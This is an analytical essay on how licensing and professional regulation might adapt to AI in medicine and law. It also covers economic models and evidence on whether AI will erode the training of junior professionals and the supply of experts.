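Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants every system to meet a common standard first, rather than negotiate its own contract with a state. He and several co-authors have proposed licensing AI much as clinicians are licensed. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in 2026. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

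The main steps have parallels in a physician's career, and Utah already has rough versions of most of them:

| Step | For a physician | For an AI system | Nearest thing in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | National licensing exams | Tests on cases it hasn't seen before | Outside clinicians review the company's plan |
| Supervised practice | Years as a resident in a hospital | Physicians approve its decisions until its record is good enough | The first 250 renewals in each group |
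| Limited scope | The acts her licence covers | Named conditions, drugs and patients | About 190 drugs, or creams for acne |
| Revocation | The board suspends her licence | The regulator withdraws permission | The office ends the agreement |

The largest gap is the lack of a licensing exam. Doctronic's application cited a company study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. The results were encouraging, but the study did not test renewing prescriptions for long-term illness, and the company's own staff co-wrote it. In a licensing exam, an independent body would set the cases and every company would face the same ones.

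But a written exam would be a poor test. A person who passes a medical exam has usually also learned to examine patients and to notice when one isn't making sense. An AI system can score very well on a written exam and still fail to ask a vomiting patient whether he has diabetes, as tests by Hua and colleagues showed. Examiners would need to test the system with patients, or at least actors, who leave out relevant information.

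Updates are another difficulty, because a company can replace its model overnight, whereas a physician changes little in the month after she passes her exams. Requiring a new exam for every update might leave patients using an outdated model for months, but requiring none would soon leave the licence with a system that nobody had tested. A regulator could require a full exam for a new model and a shorter one for small changes, but it would have to decide which changes were small. Even a short instruction can alter a model's behaviour a great deal, as it did in those tests.

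Revoking a licence would also work differently for AI. Fear of losing her licence gives a physician a reason to be careful. Software has no career to lose, so the threat has to deter the company instead. One system may treat hundreds of thousands of people, so a single fault can harm many of them before anyone notices. A regulator might still hesitate to switch it off, because that would leave all of its patients without care at once.

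An AI licence would also differ economically from a doctor's, because a licensed AI system could see as many patients as its owner had computers for. The price would therefore depend on how many companies held a licence. If the tests were so expensive that only one or two companies could afford them, those companies could charge more than they could under competition, as critics of licensing say doctors do.

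Physicians on the board that grants these licences would know what safe care looks like, but they would have the conflict of interest that Allensworth criticises in other licensing boards. The board that first oversaw Utah's Doctronic pilot had the opposite weakness, because its five members were AI specialists and none was a doctor.

### Laws that keep AI out

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions. The law firm Hooper Lundy calls the state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act one of the first laws to prohibit this explicitly. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but a company may not offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Nevada passed a similar law the same year.

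Utah chose milder rules for the same technology. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI and limits what the company can do with users' personal information. A product that a company may sell in Utah could therefore be illegal in Illinois.

These bans work best against companies that advertise therapy. A woman in Chicago can still describe her panic attacks to a general chatbot. If Illinois drives out specialised products, some of their users may turn to general chatbots, which weren't designed for therapy. Others may find a human therapist, as the law's supporters hope.

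Laws about titles, such as Oregon's and Washington's on nursing, are narrower. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence.

A New York bill introduced in 2025 would go much further. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it, in fields that include medicine and law. The owner would be liable even if it told users that they were talking to a machine. Under a rule like this, a company might have to block the tenant's question about her deposit or pay a lawyer to check the answer, which would protect lawyers from competition in giving advice as well as in work that needs their signature.

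### Software accused of practising law

American lawyers have fought over legal software before. In 1999, a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, as the unauthorised practice of law. Within months, the Texas legislature ended the ban by exempting software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer.

A program for filing bankruptcy papers did worse. Its users typed in their details, and the software chose which of their possessions to claim as exempt from creditors. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court ruled that this was practising law, because the program made decisions about each customer's case instead of just putting their answers on a form. By that standard, a chatbot that reads the tenant's lease and tells her which clause to rely on seems even closer to practising law.

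Regulators have instead tended to act against misleading advertising. DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission made the company pay $193,000 and stop claiming that the service performed like a human lawyer unless it could prove this. The commission objected that DoNotPay had never tested the claim, but didn't argue that only a lawyer may answer legal questions.

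Courts are still deciding how far the state may go in restricting who gives legal advice. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts, and argued that the US Constitution protects such advice as speech. A judge agreed in 2022. In September 2025, a federal appeals court overturned that decision and told the judge to apply a test that is easier for the state to pass. A company that defends its chatbot on free-speech grounds would face the same question, although this case doesn't involve AI.

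In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago. It alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman to reopen a disability case she had already settled, and that responding to her filings had cost the insurer a great deal. If courts accept such claims from a user's opponent, a developer could be liable for bad advice even when the user was happy with it.

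### A law firm that runs on AI

In England and Wales, giving legal advice isn't a reserved activity. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities, including conducting litigation, speaking for a client in court and preparing certain property documents. Anyone may tell a tenant what her lease means, in person or through a chatbot. A company needs authorisation only if it does reserved work.

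Garfield.Law got that authorisation in 2025 from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales. Garfield was the first firm approved to provide its legal services through AI. It helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At its launch, it charged £2 for a polite reminder to the debtor and £50 for a document such as a claim form. Many businesses would otherwise have written off the money, because a solicitor's letter could cost more than the debt.

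The regulator authorised a firm rather than licensing the AI itself. Human solicitors at the firm remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the usual insurance. The client has to approve each step. Garfield may not suggest past court cases to rely on, because language models sometimes invent them.

This resembles Utah's use of a named physician, except that Garfield's solicitors can lose their right to practise if the system does bad work, whereas Utah has agreed not to discipline a physician who merely lends her name to Doctronic's renewals. England has made very cheap legal work available while keeping the threat of discipline. This was easier there partly because unpaid invoices are much simpler to deal with than kidney failure.

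Parts of the United States have also loosened their rules. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, so an AI company can own one there. The firm still needs lawyers to take responsibility for its legal work.

### Four ways a reserved act can change

Legislators can abolish a reserved act, share it with AI or keep a human signature on it, and users can sometimes go around it whatever the law says. Each would give the woman with the bladder infection a different way to get treated:

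| Outcome | Example so far | How she might get treated | Effect on clinicians' fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolished | A birth control pill that Americans can buy without a prescription | She asks a chatbot and buys the antibiotic herself | The fee for the prescription disappears |
| Shared with AI | No full example, though Utah's later phases come close | An AI system prescribes the antibiotic | Falls towards the cost of computing |
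| Kept, with a human signature | The first phase in Utah; Garfield in England | AI prepares the prescription and a clinician approves it | Depends on how many cases one clinician may sign |
| Bypassed by users | People who use a chatbot as a therapist or represent themselves in court | She can get advice, but not the antibiotic | Falls for advice, but not for the prescription |

Abolition removes the profession's control completely, but it suits only some acts. In 2023 the FDA approved Opill, a birth control pill, for sale without a prescription after the manufacturer showed that women could tell from the label whether it was safe for them. Many more drugs could pass such a test if patients had a good chatbot to help them. Antibiotics are a harder case because overuse breeds resistant bacteria, which harm people other than the patient. A chatbot that helps one patient choose well does not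 stop others from taking antibiotics for a cold.

Most current arrangements still require a professional's signature. This suits regulators, who still have somebody to hold responsible, and professionals, who are still needed. But the requirement protects professionals' income only if the law also makes them do real work before signing. A clinician who spends three minutes checking each case could sign 160 prescriptions in an eight-hour day. If she checks only one case in ten, she could sign 1,600. A state could therefore require a clinician's signature on every prescription and still need very few clinicians.

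Users can do without a lawyer more easily than a doctor, because they can send a letter to a landlord without anyone's permission but still need a prescription for an antibiotic. So if AI companies gain no new legal powers, lawyers who serve individuals are likely to lose routine work before physicians do.

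## Whether enough experts will still be trained

Junior lawyers learn from routine work that teaches experienced lawyers little. To write a tenant's letter, for example, a beginner has to read the lease and find the clause that matters, and her supervisor then tells her what she missed. Roberts and Wilkins (2026) argue in *The training crisis* that AI takes over the work that has trained junior lawyers in the past. If cheap answers from AI mean that fewer beginners get this practice, too few people may be ready to replace today's experts when they retire, and professional judgement could become scarce and expensive.

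AI itself might also become less useful. Checking its work takes the same expertise that using it may undermine, as Lovett (2026) points out in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*. In an experiment cited in Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task that it couldn't do. They followed its confident wrong answers because they didn't know enough to spot the mistakes.

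### Why each employer gains by cutting junior posts

Employers take a risk when they train a professional, because a rival can hire her once she is skilled. The economist Gary Becker described this problem in the 1960s. Professional firms dealt with it by giving juniors work that clients would pay for. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts. That covers her salary and her training. If AI reviews the contracts, she no longer brings in the fees that cover these costs.

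Suppose ten law firms recruit in the same city, and each has one junior post that costs $100,000 more than using AI for the same work (the figures are invented). The lawyer trained in each post will be worth $300,000 to the ten firms combined, but they are all equally likely to employ her, so each firm can expect only $30,000 of that. A firm that cuts its post saves $100,000 and loses $30,000, which leaves it $70,000 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten cut their posts, each firm loses its $30,000 share from all ten lawyers, a total of $300,000, while still saving only $100,000.

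Lovett compares this to overgrazing, where each farmer gains by adding a cow to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. He says the shortage of experts is a prediction and that nobody has observed it yet. He notes that many communities have managed shared pastures well by agreeing on rules, which a profession could do too.

Becker's answer was that juniors can pay for training by accepting lower wages. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, replies that wages can't fall below zero and that banks won't lend against knowledge because they can't repossess it. American students borrow heavily for law school, but those loans rarely cover on-the-job training. In Ide's model, training can suffer even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. If the best lawyers use AI instead of juniors, beginners may work for weaker lawyers and learn less.

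One junior's pay cut also wouldn't change how much work an industry automates. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, show that an economy can then settle into one of two states. In one, experienced people use AI to create new kinds of work, and beginners learn from it. In the other, AI does the entry-level work and hardly anyone learns. Profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to leave the bad state. Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidise the creation of new ones. A tax on all AI could backfire, because it would also discourage the creation of new tasks.

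### When training still pays

Garicano and Luis Rayo have worked out when a single firm would still find it worthwhile to train a beginner, starting with *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013). In that paper, an expert could teach a novice everything at once, but the novice has no money and can leave at any time with what he knows. The expert therefore teaches him gradually, because the novice will stay only while he has something left to learn, and keeps everything the novice produces until the training ends.

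Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces work worth $300,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%. A junior with two years of training left can leave now and live on what she already knows how to do. Or she can give the firm two more years of work and then produce $300,000 a year for herself. She will stay only if her present output is no more than $300,000 discounted by two years, which is about $246,000. If the firm has taught her more than that, she leaves. In general, with τ years of training left, her output can be at most

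H × e^(−rτ)

where H is the output of a fully trained lawyer, r is the interest rate and e is about 2.718. Her output therefore grows at the interest rate during training. Money that arrives later is worth less today by the same rate, so the two effects cancel, and every year of her work is worth as much to the firm as the first. Over T years of training, the firm gains

T × H × e^(−rT)

A longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the junior has to start with less knowledge and so produces less at first. The firm gains most when T = 1/r, which here is ten years. The junior's output then starts at H/e, or about $110,000, and the firm gains about $1.1 million in present value. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), the later version of the paper, calls this the "1/e rule". The firm gives away enough training for the junior to produce about 37% of full output,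 and the junior earns the rest of the training by working.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. AI now does whatever a beginner could do below a certain level of knowledge. Let A be the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform it. Their condition for training to survive depends on the ratio

R = H / A

If R is greater than e, the usual starting point H/e is still above A. Training lasts as long as before, and the firm gains at least as much from it. If R is less than e, the junior has to start at A. The firm then has less knowledge left to sell her, and training ends after ln(R)/r years. In a simplified version of the model, the law firm's position might change like this:

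| | Trained lawyer's yearly output (H) | Output of a novice who just beats AI (A) | R | Length of training | Firm's gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | | | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| AI mainly helps experts | $450,000 | $100,000 | 4.5 | 10 years | $1.66 million |
| AI mainly replaces beginners | $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $0.81 million |
| AI nearly matches experts | $300,000 | $270,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | $0.28 million |

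If recruiting and supervising a junior costs $500,000, the firm stops training only in the last case. So a ratio above e guarantees that the firm keeps training juniors, but the firm can also keep training them at a lower ratio if training is cheap enough.

Shorter training isn't necessarily bad. In this model the old training was too long, because experts held back knowledge to be paid for longer. A junior who finishes in four years instead of ten gains six years at full pay. But this assumes that an expert can pass on knowledge as fast as he likes. If a lawyer's judgement comes from seeing hundreds of cases go wrong over ten years, a firm with a reason to keep her for only four will leave her half-trained.

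To keep training going, Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that juniors could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or that governments could offer grants or loans. Rayo would rather universities bring students to a level above AI before they start work, though that gets harder each time AI improves.

### If professionals stop working things out

People who already have jobs may also learn less. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns some of both, and what she learns about the disease can help other doctors. If AI tells her what to do for this patient, she makes a better decision today but has less reason to work it out herself,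 and she doesn't take into account the small loss of shared knowledge to everyone else.

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, shared general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. If AI's advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut their effort when it benefits them less, this knowledge eventually falls to zero. The advice then becomes worthless, because nobody understands enough to use it. They point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, which has become less active as people ask AI instead.

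The complete collapse depends on the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, part of the shared knowledge survives. That seems closer to reality, since AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that their model has no overlapping generations, and so no older people to pass on what they know. The proposed remedy would also be hard to defend to a patient because, in the MIT Stone Center's summary, governments would first suspend AI systems of this kind and then permanently cap their accuracy.

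### Evidence that people lose skills or never gain them

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. In the main result, cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

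The comparison covered 795 colonoscopies before AI arrived and 648 after, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study wasn't randomised, and critics noted that the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than before it arrived, which suggests that something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that three months of AI made skilled doctors worse.

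There is better evidence about beginners. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In it, 52 software developers, most of them junior, worked on a task with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a later quiz without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users hadn't finished the task significantly faster. Among them, those who asked for explanations did much better in the quiz than those who let the AI write the code.

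This experiment measured learning over about an hour, and a developer might catch up after a few weeks. But its result fits an earlier experiment by Wiles and colleagues, described by Lovett, in which people did better at a task while they had AI but kept none of the advantage after losing access. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains that medical teachers call the long-term danger "never-skilling". A trainee who has always relied on AI may never have learned a skill, whereas a doctor who has lost one can practise until it returns.

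### Training that the law requires

A law firm can stop hiring beginners tomorrow. A hospital has less freedom, because the law requires doctors and nurses to practise under supervision before they work independently. In the United States, the rules look roughly like this:

| Profession | Supervised practice needed to qualify | Who mainly pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | At least a year of hospital residency, and usually three or more to specialise | Medicare and other public schemes, and hospitals |
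| Registered nurses | Clinical placements during nursing school | Students, and hospitals that lend their staff as supervisors |
| Lawyers | None in nearly every state | Law firms, and their clients through fees |
| Management consultants | None | Consulting firms and their clients |

Medicare spends well over $10 billion a year on residencies. It pays hospitals according to how many residents they train, up to a cap, so a hospital that replaced residents with AI would lose the money. This largely protects medicine from the problem of the ten law firms. Lovett also expects nursing to be less vulnerable than office professions, because nurses learn mostly through physical work that AI can't do. He considers professions without strong licensing the most vulnerable. England is stricter with lawyers than the United States and requires two years of work experience to qualify as a solicitor. If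 English firms cut junior posts, that rule could keep people out of the profession instead of getting them trained.

Requiring a training post doesn't guarantee that anyone learns in it. A resident who accepts AI's diagnosis for every patient will complete her hours without much practice at diagnosing. New nurses may never learn to plan a patient's care if their hospital's software writes the care plans.

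Young people don't seem to have been put off these professions so far. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted about 54,700 applicants to MD schools for 2025, 5% more than the year before, though fewer than the 62,000 who applied during the pandemic. Law school applicants rose by about 18% for the same year, according to the Law School Admission Council. That may partly reflect a poor job market for graduates, since more people tend to apply to law school when jobs are hard to find. In nursing, American schools turned away about 80,000 qualified applications in 2024, mainly because they lacked teachers and clinical placements. (Some people send several applications, so the number of people was smaller.)

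A fall in applications can be an early sign of a shortage, since London's taxi trade ran short of recruits long before most of its drivers had left. But applications measure only who wants to start. A law graduate still has to find a firm that will train her, and young workers in occupations exposed to AI are already finding fewer openings.

### AI as a teacher

AI could also make training faster and cheaper. Research from the 1980s found that students with a personal tutor did far better than students in an ordinary class, but few people could afford one. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor learned more in less time than students in a class built around active exercises. The tutor made them do each step of the reasoning themselves. The researchers tested the students straight after the lesson, so the trial can't show how much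 they remembered later.

In the Brookings essay, a university professor accepts that AI can teach but doubts that most people use it that way. The professor argues that students ask for the answer, and that a company whose chatbot refused to give it would lose them to a competitor. Developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used AI both to learn and to get answers, which suggests that whether people learn depends on what employers and teachers ask for.

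A hospital has more control over this than a university does. It could require residents to write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, clinicians who gave their own opinion first did almost as well as those who saw the AI's first, so the practice might reduce accuracy only slightly. Rousse and Scapini (2026) propose something similar for other professions in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, with beginners working with AI while an experienced person guides them, though somebody still has to pay for that person's time.

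Junior work has also changed before. According to a column published by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to law firms, it was never "a timeless set of tasks". Junior lawyers once copied out passages from books, then learned to search databases, and the profession kept producing experts. But juniors still had to search the databases, whereas an AI system that searches, reads and drafts may leave them without tasks of their own.

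### What senior expertise will cost

People who worry that too few experts will be trained expect experienced professionals to become more expensive as the current generation retires. Those who think AI will teach well expect more experts and lower prices. Others expect prices to fall even if training collapses, because they think AI will need less and less checking. Lovett accepts that his argument would not apply in the same way if AI became fully reliable on its own.

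Garicano combines some of these possibilities in *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025). He distinguishes AI that works alone from AI that advises people, and basic AI from expert AI:

| | Basic AI | Expert AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | Top experts earn much more and beginners lose their jobs | Employers need only a handful of the very best experts |
| Advises people | Beginners catch up somewhat and experts gain little | Beginners come close to experts, whose pay advantage shrinks |

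In September 2025, Garicano thought AI was still mostly basic. But AMIE's results against physicians suggest that medicine, at least in diagnosis, is already moving into the right-hand column, where experience loses value.

The price depends on whether the supply of experts or the need for them falls faster. Suppose a profession has 10,000 senior members, 300 retire each year, and 300 juniors who started ten years earlier take their place. If firms halve junior hiring today, nothing happens to the number of seniors for ten years, after which it falls by 150 a year. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, prices after 20 years might look like this:

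| | Senior professionals | Demand at the old price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring halves, AI still needs as much checking | 8,500 | 10,000 | up 38% |
| Junior hiring halves, AI cuts the need for experts by 30% | 8,500 | 7,000 | down 32% |
| AI teaching lets firms train half as many juniors again | 11,500 | 10,000 | down 24% |

The ten-year delay makes the problem hard to correct. Junior lawyers whom firms didn't hire in 2023 would have become senior in the early 2030s, so today's pay for experienced lawyers can't yet reflect their absence. If a shortage appears, firms that start training again will need another ten years to end it.
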